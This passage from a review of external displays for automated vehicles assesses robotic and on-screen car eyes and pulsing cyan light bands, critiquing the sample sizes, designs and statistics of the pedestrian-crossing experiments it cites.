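The experiment by Lee, Sidorov and colleagues showed a milder version of this. Flashing headlights raised crossings in the uncertain middle of the approach from 21% to 34% of trials when the car was yielding, and from 11% to 17% when it was slowing for a queue ahead. By the same formula, d' rises from about 0.42 to 0.54. These values are rough because the percentages count trials in which people had already crossed, but they suggest that the headlights mostly made people more willing to cross. Rating scales can show the same pattern. In *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated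 Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (2022), an animated light band on a small car raised willingness to cross by 1.8 points when the car yielded and by 1.7 when it did not.

Measuring rare errors takes more than a few trials in which the vehicle does not yield. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues gave each of the 29 people they analysed six such trials per signal, or 174 per signal in total. If dangerous crossings doubled from 5% to 10% of those trials, they would rise from about nine to about 17, a difference that chance could produce fairly easily.

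### What biases the results

Practice changes behaviour even when the car stays the same. When Joisten and colleagues tested people in three sessions, the score for an ordinary yielding car with no signal rose from 0.70 to 0.84. In the first session the car that appeared automated scored higher than the ordinary one (0.80 against 0.70), but the gap closed later. Joisten and colleagues suggest this may be because the ordinary car always came first, so people had already had some practice when they met the other. The ordinary car also had a visible driver, so the comparison could not have isolated the effect of the lights even if the order had varied.

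Participants in the experiment by Lee, Sidorov and colleagues became more cautious over the trials, after meeting cars that slowed down for other reasons. The mix of trials therefore affects the result, and an effect measured over 90 crossings in an hour may differ from the effect on a pedestrian meeting such a car for the first time.

Studies differ in whether they explain the signal to participants beforehand. Joisten and colleagues trained participants at the start of every session, and Martín Serrano and colleagues described the signal in writing, so their results apply to people who already know what it means. Cumbal and colleagues and Lee, Sidorov and colleagues explained nothing, which is closer to the situation of a pedestrian who has never seen the signal. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon, 2026) proposes a 223-question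 checklist as a common standard for comparing designs. It scores ease of understanding by the share of people who understand a signal after nine encounters, so a signal that nobody understands at first could still get full marks.

A study needs a proper no-signal condition to show that a signal is better than braking alone. Cumbal and colleagues made a video of the bus without signals, but they always showed it first, as practice, and left it out of the comparison. Their results rank the three designs against one another but don't show whether any of them is better than a bus without signals.

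Studies often test small groups of young adults. The final analysis by Joisten and colleagues covered 17 people, from a sample aged 21 to 26, and Lee, Sidorov and colleagues recruited 30 people aged 20 to 36, partly through the students' union. Such samples provide little evidence about older pedestrians, who may walk more slowly and judge gaps differently. They are also too small to rule out a useful difference between two signals when a study finds no significant one.

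With larger samples, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Cumbal and colleagues found a significant effect of design on response time (p = 0.024), but design accounted for only 0.9% of the variation. The largest difference between two designs was 0.23 standard deviations, so a person shown the faster design would respond sooner than a person shown the slower one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the designs made no difference.

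## How do eyes on a car work, and what have tests of them found?

For an eye display to work, the vehicle must detect a pedestrian and turn the eyes toward them, and the pedestrian must take this as a sign that the vehicle has detected them. Engineers have built working prototypes with eyes that turn. Since 2017, researchers have mostly tested how pedestrians interpret the eyes, usually with small groups and often in virtual reality.

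### How the eyes find a person

In several of these tests an experimenter controlled the eyes by hand. A group at the University of Tokyo has also built a version that runs by itself. Qian, Wu and colleagues describe how it works in *Development of Eye-movement Control in Self-driving Cars*. They exhibited the car at the Japanese trade fair CEATEC in 2022. Its eyes are black plastic balls under clear domes, each turned by two motors.

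1. A camera on the front of the car films the road ahead.
2. Software picks out the people in each frame.
3. The software estimates each person's distance, speed and posture and ranks them. The nearest person normally comes first, for up to five seconds at a time, but someone who is walking towards the car, moving fast or waving can also get priority.
4. The software locates the head of the top-ranked person in the image.
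5. It converts that position into an angle, and the motors turn the eyes by up to 45 degrees in any direction.

In an earlier version, the eyes moved as much as three to five seconds after the camera detected someone, because commands arrived faster than the motors could carry them out. Qian and colleagues cut the delay to between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds in good light, and to about 0.8 seconds when the eyes had to move a lot. They also made the eyes hold their position for a few frames when the software loses track of someone, instead of snapping back to the centre.

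Qian and colleagues aimed for a working range of 75 centimetres to 3.5 metres from the front of the car, because people further away hardly noticed that the eyes were on them and the eyes could not turn far enough for anyone closer. A car at 20 km/h covers 3.5 metres in about 0.6 seconds, roughly the time the eyes take to react, so the system as built suits a vehicle that is standing still or moving very slowly. Detection errors also rose when more than six people were in range, and Qian and colleagues say they would switch the eyes off or use another signal in a crowd.

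### What a look can promise

A pedestrian at the kerb who sees the eyes turn towards them might think the car has seen them or that it will stop. Gaze directly supports the first message, which is about detection, but the pedestrian has to infer the second, which is about intention. That inference is fairly safe with a human driver, because few drivers will knowingly hit somebody they are looking at.

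An automated vehicle may detect a pedestrian on the kerb and correctly keep going, for instance because its traffic light is green. If its eyes turn to the pedestrian, they accurately show that the vehicle has detected someone, but they may persuade that person to step out. If the eyes stay on the road, they don't mislead anyone about stopping, but they then signal only whether the vehicle is yielding, not whether it has detected someone.

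Experiments have mostly left out the case where a vehicle has seen a pedestrian but won't stop. In a test that Chang, Toda and colleagues ran in Tokyo in 2022, the vehicle had either noticed the pedestrian and was going to stop, or had not noticed and was going to drive on. ScienceAlert quotes their reasoning that a car that is not looking has not recognised the pedestrian, so the pedestrian can judge that it is unsafe to cross. That is sound for the two cases they tested, but the test doesn't show what people do in the case it left out.

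Jaguar Land Rover (2018) also combined the two meanings when it announced its trial of virtual eyes, saying the eyes signalled that the vehicle had identified the pedestrian and intended to take avoiding action. Pete Bennett, the company's research manager, distinguished them, saying the trial was meant to find out whether people need to know a vehicle's intentions or only that it has recognised them.

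Most people take a car's gaze as a sign of attention. In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026), 20 people crossed in front of a real automated car. Afterwards, 18 said the car's eyes showed that it was aware of them, and the other two thought the eyes pointed to where it would drive next.

Their reading is understandable, because researchers from the same group had earlier used eyes for that purpose. In *I am going this way*, Gui, Toda and colleagues (2022) mounted robotic eyes on a car and pointed them in the direction the car was about to take. In virtual reality, participants told five directions apart faster and with fewer errors than they did with ordinary turn signals.

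Part of that advantage arises because a turn signal can show only left, right or straight on. If two of the five directions were to the left, two to the right and one straight ahead, someone who read every turn signal perfectly would still have to guess between two roads four times out of five, and would be right 60% of the time. But the experiment shows that people can tell quite precisely where a car's eyes are pointing.

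Designers could use eyes turned to the left to mean either "I have seen the person on the left" or "I am turning left". A pedestrian waiting on the left-hand corner could think the car has seen them when it is signalling that it is about to turn across their path.

### Why flat eyes seem to look at everyone

People judge where an eye is pointing largely from how much white shows on each side of the iris. When they view a flat picture from the side, the iris and the white narrow by the same proportion, so the iris still seems to be in the same place in the eye. This is why a portrait whose eyes look out of the canvas appears to look at every visitor in the room.

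A flat screen on a car has the same problem. If the eyes are drawn looking straight out, everyone in front of the car can feel looked at. If they are drawn looking to one side, they seem to look past everyone, including the person the designer meant to address. A flat screen can therefore show attention or inattention in general, but it cannot easily pick out one of two people.

A ball avoids this because its iris has a real position in space. The person it points at sees the iris centred, while a neighbour sees more white on one side. A domed screen should have the same property. Sejima (2026) used one in *i-EyFuze* but did not test it against a flat screen.

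In the first Tokyo version, both ball-shaped eyes turned to the same angle and so pointed in parallel. Qian and colleagues report that two people standing in different places could each believe the eyes were looking at them. They fixed this by estimating the person's distance and setting each eye's angle separately, so that the eyes turn inwards for someone close. Test users then reported a clear sense of being watched.

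Turning the eyes inwards helps less the further away the pedestrian is. If the eyes are 1 metre apart and the pedestrian is straight ahead, each eye has to turn inwards by 34 degrees when the pedestrian is 75 centimetres away, 8 degrees at 3.5 metres and only 1.4 degrees at 20 metres.

Distance also makes it harder to tell which of two people standing close together the eyes are looking at. If the two stand a metre apart, 20 metres from the car, an eye turns about 3 degrees to shift from one to the other. On an eye 30 centimetres across, that moves the iris less than 8 millimetres, which is close to the finest detail that normal eyesight can resolve from 20 metres. A designer could exaggerate the movement so that the eyes clearly turn to one kerb, but then they would no longer point at a particular person.

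### Early tests, in virtual reality and on a mock street

In *Eyes on a Car* (2017), Chang, Toda and colleagues put participants in a virtual street where an approaching car turned its eyes to them if it was going to stop. Participants made the correct decision about crossing more quickly than with an ordinary car, and they felt safer when the eyes looked at them. Later work suggests that this result applies less widely than it first seemed to, partly because of how people behave in real streets and partly because the car in the experiment looked at participants whenever it was going to stop, and only then.

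A year later, Jaguar Land Rover ran a trial with real vehicles, small self-driving pods built by the British firm Aurrigo, on a mock street in Coventry. Engineers recorded how much pedestrians waiting to cross trusted the pod before and after its screen eyes made "eye contact". The company said that more than 500 people took part in the wider study. It cited a survey by the American motoring organisation AAA in which 63% of people said they would feel less safe sharing the road with a self-driving vehicle.

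The announcement gives no trust scores, so the trial is not evidence that the eyes worked. The before-and-after design would also have made a rise in trust hard to interpret, since a pedestrian may trust a pod more simply because it has slowed down between the two measurements. Jaguar Land Rover (2019) later tested projections onto the road in the same programme, this time comparing trust with and without the signal.

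In the best-known experiment, published in 2022, Chang and colleagues fitted a golf cart with two large robotic eyes, covered its windscreen to hide the driver and filmed it with 360-degree cameras (University of Tokyo, *Can eyes on self-driving cars reduce accidents?*, 2022). Nine men and nine women, all Japanese and aged 18 to 49, then watched the recordings in a headset. The four scenes showed the cart with and without eyes, both when it was going to stop and when it was not. Each participant made 40 decisions and had three seconds for each.

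The men often made the dangerous decision to cross when the cart was not going to stop, but did so less often when it had eyes. The women more often made the opposite mistake of waiting for a cart that was going to stop, and they also did this less often when it had eyes. The eyes had little effect on the men's unnecessary waiting or the women's dangerous crossings. Holderith (2022), in *These Silly Eyes May Make Self-Driving Cars Safer, Researchers Say*, reports from the full paper that the eyes cut the men's unsafe crossings by as much as 64%. The women had no statistically significant gain in safety, apparently because they were more careful to begin with.

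The participants' feelings did not match their behavior. Most of the men said the direction of the eyes made no difference to them, although their decisions had changed, while the women overwhelmingly said they felt safer with the eyes. Neither group particularly liked the eyes.

The press release presents the difference between men and women as the surprise of the study, but nine people per group is too few to establish it. A simple test could count how many of the nine men improved. If the eyes had no effect, at least seven of the nine would still change in the same direction in about 18% of such experiments, and at least eight would in about 4%, so the result passes the usual 5% threshold only if at least eight men change in the same direction. A comparison between the two groups is weaker still. With nine people in each, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only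 if it is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other also does not show that the groups differ.

A simpler explanation doesn't require any difference between the sexes. The eyes always correctly showed whether the cart would stop, so they should help people learn to make fewer of the mistakes they tend to make, whether stepping out too readily or hanging back. That would increase d', a measure of how well people distinguish carts that will stop from carts that won't.

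The test favored the eyes in one respect. According to the university's description, participants didn't know whether the cart had noticed anyone when it had no eyes, so its movement gave them little to go by in the three seconds allowed. The researchers warn that the group was small, that they tested only one situation and that people may choose differently on a real road.

### Eyes on real cars

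In *A Field Study on Pedestrians' Thoughts toward a Car with Gazing Eyes* (2023), Gui, Toda and colleagues drove a real car with physical eyes through a public open space and turned the eyes toward people who had received no explanation. They collected opinions by questionnaire and sorted the answers into themes. They wanted to generate hypotheses rather than measure an effect, and they did not compare response times. Sejima concludes from the study that pedestrians tended to go by the turn signals, and that the car's gaze did not necessarily guide them any better.

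Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on a public road in Nottingham, described in *On face value*. They drove a Nissan Leaf around the university campus with the driver hidden inside a costume shaped like a car seat. A second researcher posed as a passenger in the back and switched the displays. The route had three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing, and the car gave way to everybody. The researchers coded the behaviour of 520 pedestrians from video, and 64 people answered a survey.

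One of the three displays was a face on the front of the bonnet, with eyes that moved from side to side as if scanning. When the car gave way, the eyes stopped on the pedestrian's side, the face smiled and a speech bubble appeared with the words "I am giving way". Another was an abstract eye on a strip of lamps above the windscreen. The eye swept from side to side, narrowed like a pupil and blinked to show that the car was giving way. The last showed a picture of a car with the words "Giving way", and the abstract eye marked which side the pedestrian was on. On some circuits the car had no display.

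Pedestrians looked at the car for an average of 2.9 seconds when it showed the face and 1.9 seconds when it showed nothing. They also took longer to cross, at 8.5 seconds compared with 7.6. Large and colleagues attributed this to curiosity rather than confusion, since some people stopped to take photographs. Whatever the reason, the longer crossings would be a drawback on a busy street unless the effect wore off with familiarity.

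Much of the benefit may have come from the words. The face and the picture of a car both had text, and 15 of the 23 people who rated the face found its message clear, as did 14 of the 23 who rated the car. The abstract eye had no text, and 15 of the 18 people who rated it called it unclear. However, it looked so little like an eye that it is a harsh test of whether eyes work without words. The study did not test a recognisable pair of eyes without a smile or caption.

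Most people had also decided before they noticed any display. Of 43 respondents who were waiting to cross, 17 said they noticed the display before deciding, and only 10 said it influenced them. Respondents mainly said that the car's speed, distance and position mattered most. Three of the four crossing places were zebra crossings, where pedestrians expect a car to stop anyway, so a display might have more effect on an unmarked road. Of the 64 people surveyed, 42 were aged 18 to 24, and the survey left out most of the people on the video.

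Gui, Li and colleagues tested eyes on a car that was actually driving itself. A screen on the front of the car showed the eyes, which turned towards the pedestrian if the car was going to stop and away if it was not. The car approached at no more than 20 km/h on a closed site in Japan, and the 20 participants walked across when they judged it safe. Each participant encountered a stopping car and a passing car, both with the eyes and with no display.

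Gui and colleagues' 2026 study found no reliable overall effect of the display on when people began to cross (p = 0.52). This result doesn't clearly show how people respond to eyes, because the study mainly tested whether AI could stand in for human participants. Half the data in the analysis came from AI models that had each been given one participant's profile and shown video of the car. The interviews are more useful because they kept people and models separate. Participants generally said that relying on speed and distance alone made them more anxious, and that a display reassured them.

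### Showing pedestrians their own reflection

Sejima's design is meant to make clear whom the eye is looking at by showing that person's moving silhouette in it. A camera films the pedestrian, and software cuts out the figure about 25 times a second, fills it in grey and draws it over the pupil on a domed display.

The display was mounted on a small robot at about the height of a car's headlights. Thirty Japanese students in their twenties took part in the experiment. The robot started 3 metres from a stop line on a mock crossing and stopped near the line. The eye appeared only after the robot had stopped. The participant walked across and back while watching one of three versions: the pupil alone, the silhouette alone, or the silhouette on the pupil.

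Participants compared the versions in pairs and chose the one that gave them more of a sense that the vehicle had recognised them. Sejima turned the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each option a strength, written π, and assumes that the probability of choosing option i over option j is

P(i over j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

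The strengths have no unit, so Sejima scaled them to add up to 100. The silhouette on the pupil scored 49, the pupil alone 36 and the silhouette alone 15. Putting the scores back into the formula gives almost exactly the students' choices.

| Pair | Students who chose the former | Observed share | Share from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette on pupil, or pupil alone | 17 of 30 | 0.57 | 49 / (49 + 36) = 0.58 |
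| Silhouette on pupil, or silhouette alone | 23 of 30 | 0.77 | 49 / (49 + 15) = 0.77 |
| Pupil alone, or silhouette alone | 21 of 30 | 0.70 | 36 / (36 + 15) = 0.71 |

The close match means only that the preferences are consistent with one another, not that the gap between 49 and 36 is real. If students had no preference between the pupil with the silhouette and the pupil without it, about 58% of such experiments would still produce a split at least as uneven as 17 to 13. The experiment does support the conclusion that people want to see an eye, because both versions with a pupil beat the silhouette alone by margins that chance would seldom produce.

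The questionnaire results were similar. Students rated each version from 1 to 7 on nine questions, and Sejima reports significant differences between the combined version and the pupil alone on intention to cross, trust, fear and the feeling that the vehicle had noticed their appearance. Sejima lists no significant difference between these two versions on whether students felt the vehicle had recognised them, which is what the silhouette is meant to convey.

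The eye appeared only after the robot had stopped, so the students already knew from its movement that it was yielding. The experiment therefore measured how people feel in front of a stationary vehicle and cannot show whether the eye would help anyone decide earlier.

Sejima also proposes ways to show the vehicle's intention that the experiment did not include. The eyelids would slowly close as the vehicle slows down, as if drowsy, and the gaze would shift to the far side of the road to lead the pedestrian across. But a pedestrian might take the closing eyes to mean that the vehicle has stopped watching, which would work against the display's main message.

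### Faces, feelings and a view from all sides

Other designers have used the eyes to convey more than detection. In *My Eyes Speak* (2023), Wang, Wijenayake and colleagues replaced a vehicle's headlights with eyes that express emotion, for use in spaces that cars and pedestrians share. According to Sejima's summary, the expressions made the vehicle seem less threatening and more acceptable. The University of Sydney's *Affective AV Interaction* describes a programme that began with a survey on video prototypes and moved on to virtual reality. It studies how sociable a vehicle seems, rather than whether people correctly judge that it will stop.

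In 2022 Rouchitsas and Alm proposed replacing the missing driver with a virtual human character on the windscreen, which would acknowledge the pedestrian and show what the vehicle was going to do. Eyes alone blur these two messages, but the character can look at someone and then nod or shake its head. Their follow-up, *Smiles and Angry Faces vs. Nods and Head Shakes*, compares how quickly and accurately people respond to facial expressions and head movements as signs that a vehicle will or won't yield. A character drawn on a flat windscreen would still seem to look at everyone in front of it, as a portrait does, so two people at the kerb couldn't tell which of them it was nodding to.

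Verstegen, Dey and Pfleging's *CommDisk* (2021) is a 360-degree display meant to address people all around the vehicle. They argue that a message is never unambiguous if it shows only the vehicle's intention, only its awareness of others or only its path. The tests of eyes support this claim for awareness.

### Creepy, hard to see and aimed at one person

Many people's first objection is that eyes on a car are unsettling. Some of the Tokyo participants in 2022 found them cute, while others found them creepy or scary, and Gui, Li and colleagues cite work in which people felt spied on. Large and colleagues discuss the "uncanny valley", a drop in how much people like an artificial thing when it looks almost human.

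Cartoon eyes look so unlike human ones that the uncanny valley is probably not the main concern. In Nottingham, people liked the face most on average, rating it 4.1 out of 5 against 3.7 and 3.6 for the other displays, although the difference was not statistically reliable. The researchers also saw people smile and laugh at it. Takeo Igarashi, who leads the Tokyo group, says that they built the simplest eyes they could afford and that a professional designer would do better, but that pleasing everybody would probably still be hard. Such dislike matters to a carmaker, but it matters less for safety as long as people who dislike the eyes can still read them.

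Distance is a more serious problem. People who step out in front of a moving car usually decide to do so while it is still far away, but the automatic eyes in Tokyo worked best within 3.5 metres. Bigger eyes and bigger movements would help. One respondent in Nottingham called the front display hard to ignore, but 25 of the 43 people waiting to cross had not noticed any display before they started to cross. Eyes seem better suited to places where vehicles move at walking pace and people are close by. Visitors to the trade fair in 2022 suggested using them on delivery robots, heavy machinery and self-driving wheelchairs.

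The last complaint is that a pair of eyes can signal to only one person at a time. Chang and colleagues reply that human drivers have the same limit, and Large and colleagues add that critics seldom hold it against drivers. On this view, pedestrians in a group look at the driver's face and assume the driver is aware of them all.

When a driver glances at one pedestrian, the others mostly can't see it, but everyone at the kerb can see when large eyes on the bonnet are turned towards somebody else. In the code used in Tokyo, eyes turned away mean "do not cross", so a second pedestrian would get that message from a car that was stopping for both people.

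## How does a light band say that the car will stop?

A light band can signal to everyone at the kerb at once, but people have to learn what its signals mean. Designers need a signal that people rarely misread at first and learn quickly.

### What a band can vary

A designer can vary a strip of lamps in five ways:

- Colour, most often cyan, green, white or red.
- Brightness over time. The band can glow steadily, flash on and off, or pulse, which means fade smoothly between dim and bright.
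- Pulse rate. Experiments between 2022 and 2026 used rates from 0.4 to 0.8 pulses a second.
- Direction of movement. A patch of light can sweep from side to side, or run from the ends of the band to the middle.
- The part that lights up, which can be the whole band or only the segment nearest a pedestrian.

Designers have used inward-moving light for opposite messages. Bazilinskyy and colleagues describe a strip tested by Lagström and Lundgren (2015) that expanded to show that the car was yielding and contracted to show that it was starting to move. In *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the light sweeps inwards when the car brakes for a pedestrian. Someone who had learned the first signal could think the second meant that the car was about to drive off.

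### One complete scheme

Dey, Senan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal eHMIs*, use a code that many recent experiments share in some form. The band sits on the front bumper and works like this:

1. While the car is driving itself and does not intend to yield, the band glows a steady cyan.
2. When the car intends to yield, the whole band dims and glows 0.75 times a second.
3. When the car wants to drive on, the band returns to a steady glow.

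The brightness follows a smooth wave. If the band dims completely at its lowest point, its brightness at time t, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

B(t) = ½ [1 + sin(2πft)]

where f is the pulse rate. At 0.75 pulses a second, a full cycle takes 1.33 seconds and the band needs 0.67 seconds to fade from brightest to dimmest.

A pedestrian therefore has to watch for a moment to tell a pulsing band from a steady one. In a quarter-second glance centred on the brightest point, the brightness changes by only about 8%, so the pedestrian could easily mistake the pulse for a steady glow. That mistake is fairly safe, because a steady glow means that the car is not going to yield. But it delays the pedestrian, and a slower pulse delays them longer. At 0.4 pulses a second, the band takes 1.25 seconds to fade from brightest to dimmest.

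Faster flashing would be easier to notice, but it would look more like a turn signal or hazard lights, which flash one to two times a second.

Designers also disagree about what the band should do when the car is not yielding. *eHMI for All* (2026) extends the slow-pulsing band to all four sides of the car, so that cyclists and other drivers can see it too, and lights it only when the car is going to yield. A pedestrian who sees no light may then not know whether the car will not stop, has a broken band, or is an ordinary car with a human driver. The steady glow used by Dey and colleagues removes some of that doubt, but pedestrians have to learn that a lit band can mean the car is not stopping.

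### Why cyan, and why not green

Cyan, a blue-green that some researchers call turquoise, became the usual colour largely because it had no established meaning in traffic. Red, amber and green are used for traffic lights, white for headlights, and blue in many countries for police cars and ambulances. Werner's *New Colours for Autonomous Driving* (2018) compared turquoise, which the carmaker Daimler had proposed, with yellow, mint green and purple or magenta as ways to mark out automated vehicles. Bazilinskyy and colleagues add that turquoise is easy to see and that people with colour-deficient vision can perceive it.

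In *Light-Based External Human Machine Interface*, Faas and Baumann (2019) compared turquoise and white lamps on the roof of a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle. Their 59 participants encountered the car at a street crossing and in a parking lot. In both places, turquoise did better than white for visibility, for how easily people could tell it from other lights, and for their sense of safety and trust. One respondent to the online survey by Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggested a reason, which was that white lights might be mistaken for the usual car lights.

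Faas and Baumann tested marker lamps. Their result supports turquoise as a colour that people notice and recognise as something new, but it doesn't show that anyone would take it as a sign that the car is stopping.

Dey and colleagues (2020) showed 400 people online a light band on a yielding car, in five colours and with three animations, and concluded that cyan was a neutral colour for a yielding message. Wang, Tomitsch and colleagues (2026), in *From Passersby to Placemaking*, still rely on this survey for their pulsing cyan band, though they note that it tested the band outside any particular setting. People who judge an animation on a screen also have no reason to hurry and risk nothing by guessing wrong.

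Cyan is neutral only if people see it as cyan. Some participants in a 2022 crossing experiment in Munich, described below, called the cyan band green, and one participant in the 2026 online test by Cumbal and colleagues called it blue. Seeing green brings back the traffic-light meaning, while seeing blue may suggest an emergency vehicle.

Wang and colleagues came across the second problem in virtual reality. One of their designs made the whole vehicle glow in time with the band. They made the glow blue because pilot testers had trouble seeing a cyan band on a cyan vehicle. The illumination reminded some of the 25 participants of emergency vehicles, and eight said that this or another aspect of the glow felt assertive, as if they were supposed to get out of the vehicle's way, which is the opposite of the intended message. The size of the glowing area may have contributed as much as the colour.

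#### The case for green

People already associate green with "go", and members of the public choose it when they design a signal themselves. Cumbal and colleagues asked people to sketch signals for an automated bus and analysed the ideas of 66 of them. Of these, 52 proposed lights. The most frequent idea was a band around the whole vehicle that turned green when it was safe to cross.

People responded faster to the design built from the most popular ideas, with a band that changed from cyan to green, than to one with a pulsing cyan band. The difference cannot be attributed to colour alone, because the popular design also showed a pedestrian icon and projected a zebra crossing onto the road. The cyan band also began pulsing late, when the bus was 5 metres from the pedestrian, although the bus had started braking at 20 metres. If the bus braked evenly from 36 km/h, it stopped two seconds after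 the pulsing began, which left time for one and a half pulses.

Green can mean that the car is going or that the pedestrian may go, and designers have used it both ways. In the video of Jaguar Land Rover's 2018 concept, the front lights are green while the vehicle is driving and red as it stops, so the colours describe the vehicle. Cumbal's participants wanted a band that turns green when the vehicle stops, so the colour addresses the pedestrian.

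The photograph survey that Bazilinskyy and colleagues ran around New Year 2019 also varied the colour of the display, and it suggests how little colour does on its own. The table gives the share of respondents who would feel safe to cross:

| Panel | "Yes" with no text | "Yes" with the word WALK |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 24.7% | 85.6% |
| Red | 19.6% | 63.8% |
| White | 14.7% | 80.7% |

Changing the panel from red to green raised the share by only 5 percentage points without text, but by 22 points with WALK on the display. Green reinforced a message people already understood but did not convey one by itself. Between 23% and 28% of respondents were unsure about the blank panels, and their comments show why. One thought the red panel meant the car had completely stopped. Another read red as "stop" and green as "walk", and a third asked, "for whom is red?"

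Still photographs are weak evidence about a pulsing band, but Bazilinskyy and colleagues also cite a survey by Fridman and colleagues (2019) in which most respondents found green or red headlamps and strips ambiguous.

Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter (2020) showed two groups of 2,000 people images of a car with a display in one of 729 colours. They concluded that a signal meaning "please cross" should be green. For "please do not cross", they advised against green and red and suggested neutral colours such as cyan, yellow or purple. These findings are compatible with using a cyan band for yielding, because "please cross" is an instruction, and a designer who wants to avoid instructions has a reason to avoid green. But a neutral colour doesn't hint at what the car will do, so the animation alone has to show that it will stop.

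In *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, the light band is cyan while the car drives and brakes. Once the car has stopped, it projects a green zebra crossing onto the road, which makes it clear that the green is for pedestrians.

### Pulsing, flashing or sweeping

In the 2020 survey by Dey and colleagues, people preferred a band that flashed or pulsed as a whole to one on which light moved sideways. Faas and Baumann (2020) used a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle and found that a steady or flashing light was better than a sweeping one at showing that the car would yield. People also found the steady and flashing lights easier to learn and liked them more.

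A likely reason is that people look for a meaning in the direction of sideways movement. They might think it shows which way to walk or which way the car will turn, and some cars already have turn signals that sweep outwards.

Faas and Baumann found that a steady light could work as a yielding signal, but in the usual scheme, which Dey and colleagues use, a steady light means that the car will keep driving. Either code can work for people who have learned it, but having both on the same street is dangerous.

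Researchers do not always mean the same thing by "pulsing". *Light-based external Human-Machine Interfaces* compares four animations in colourless light, and its pulsing lamp appears to grow and shrink. The results may therefore not apply to a band that stays the same size and only changes brightness.

The design of the signal might matter less after people have had some practice. In a 2024 experiment, Dey and colleagues showed 29 people videos of an approaching car with the pulsing band, a repeating bell, a hum that fell in pitch as the car slowed, or a combination of these. Any signal made people more willing to cross in front of a yielding car than no signal, but there was no difference found between the signals. Dey and colleagues concluded that such signals tend to work once people have learned them, and that the design then matters relatively little. A sample of 29 could miss a modest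 difference. If the conclusion is right, though, the main reason to prefer one signal to another is how quickly people new to it can learn it.

### How long people take to learn it

*Learning to interpret novel eHMI* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on learning, from a walk-in simulator at the University of Leeds. Twenty people encountered a car with a novel signal, a cyan band around the windscreen that pulsed 0.4 times a second. Another twenty encountered a car that flashed its headlights, a signal drivers already use. All were aged between 19 and 34, and nobody explained either signal to them.

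Participants stood beside a single-lane road while two cars approached, and they could cross between them. The second car either kept its speed or began to brake 38.5 metres away and stopped 2.5 metres short. Each participant did three blocks of 48 trials. In each block, the second car braked with the signal in 12 trials, braked without it in 12, and neither braked nor signalled in 24. The signal came on as braking began, and a car that signalled always stopped, so participants could learn what the signal meant by watching.

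Response time was measured from when the first car had passed until the participant started to cross. On average, participants started 1.10 seconds earlier when a braking car flashed its headlights, and 0.21 seconds earlier when it used the light band, than when it gave no signal.

The average hides the learning. Lee and colleagues published the mean response time for every combination of speed, gap and block, and averaging these gives the gain from each signal in each block:

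| Signal | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsing cyan band | 0.04 s earlier | 0.26 s earlier | 0.27 s earlier |
| Flashing headlights | 1.43 s earlier | 0.89 s earlier | 0.95 s earlier |

The band had practically no effect in the first block. Participants needed about 12 encounters with it before it began to change when they crossed, and its effect did not grow from the second block to the third. Flashing headlights worked from the start. The Highway Code says that British drivers should flash their headlights only to let others know they are there, but many do it to mean "after you", and pedestrians have learned this meaning from them.

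The headlights were also easier to see. In a fourth block, participants pressed a button as soon as they noticed the signal. They noticed the headlights when the car was 31.3 metres away and the band when it was 27.8 metres away, a difference of about 0.3 seconds for a car braking from 30 mph. The headlights brought crossings forward by 0.9 seconds more than the band did, so visibility can explain perhaps a third of the gap. Lee and colleagues attribute the rest to familiarity. Their earlier study, *Understanding the Messages Conveyed by Automated Vehicles* (2019), found that 20 people associated both signals with giving way but ranked the headlights higher.

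The slow pulse was probably a disadvantage too. A car braking from 30 mph in this experiment took 5.4 seconds to stop, so the band completed only about two pulses before the car stopped. At 0.75 pulses a second, it would have completed four.

The size of the headlights' early advantage is also uncertain. In the first block, people in the headlight group waited 3.29 seconds before crossing in front of a braking car that gave no signal, compared with 2.62 seconds in the band group. This may be a chance difference between two groups of twenty, or people who had quickly learned that stopping cars flash their headlights may have become wary of a car that didn't. In that case, the signal made people slower in front of unsignalled cars as well as faster in front of signalled ones. By the third block, the two groups' waits in front of unsignalled cars were nearly equal, at 2.46 and 2.34 seconds.

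Pedestrians crossed earlier but did not feel safer. On a four-point scale, perceived safety rose from 3.30 to 3.44 with the band and from 3.36 to 3.38 with the headlights, and the difference between these gains was not significant.

#### From a simulator to a street

Twelve encounters take about 15 minutes in a simulator. A pedestrian for whom an automated car stops twice a week would need six weeks to have as many, and longer if some of the cars used a different light code. Pedestrians on a street also don't see a series of identical trials that they can compare.

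Explaining the signal can help people cross sooner. The European research project interACT tested three signals in BMW's pedestrian simulator, and crossing times did not differ between them when people met them without explanation. When the researchers explained what the signals meant, people crossed sooner with the pulsing band. In a 2026 study, Wang and colleagues emailed each participant a slide explaining the band three days before the session and again the day before, then showed it once more on arrival. In a 2026 experiment by Cumbal and colleagues, participants who received no explanation frequently judged the cyan design unclear and relied on the movement of the bus. The pulsing band is now the standard research signal for yielding, but these two studies suggest that people still do not understand it without an explanation.

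The three-session experiment by Joisten and colleagues (2022) had more encouraging results for people who have learned what the signals mean. Its 21 participants were trained in every session, so the study measured how their confidence grew, not whether they could work out the signals themselves. One group met a car with a small steady lamp on each side of the roof, which showed only that the car was driving itself. For the other group, the segment of the roof band nearest the participant also lit up when the car had detected them, and pulsed once every two seconds when the car was going to yield.

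By the third session, people with the fuller signal held down the "safe to cross" button in every trial once the yielding car was within 10 metres. Some people with the steady lamp still let go at about 5 metres and pressed again as the car came to a stop. But scores for the whole approach rose from 0.81 to 0.84 with the fuller signal and from 0.79 to 0.87 with the steady lamp, with no significant difference between the two. One group had seven people and the other had ten, so the close-range pattern justifies little more than a larger study.

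Faas, Kao and Baumann (2020), in a video experiment that Joisten and colleagues cite, also found that people decided faster and felt safer and more confident over three sessions.

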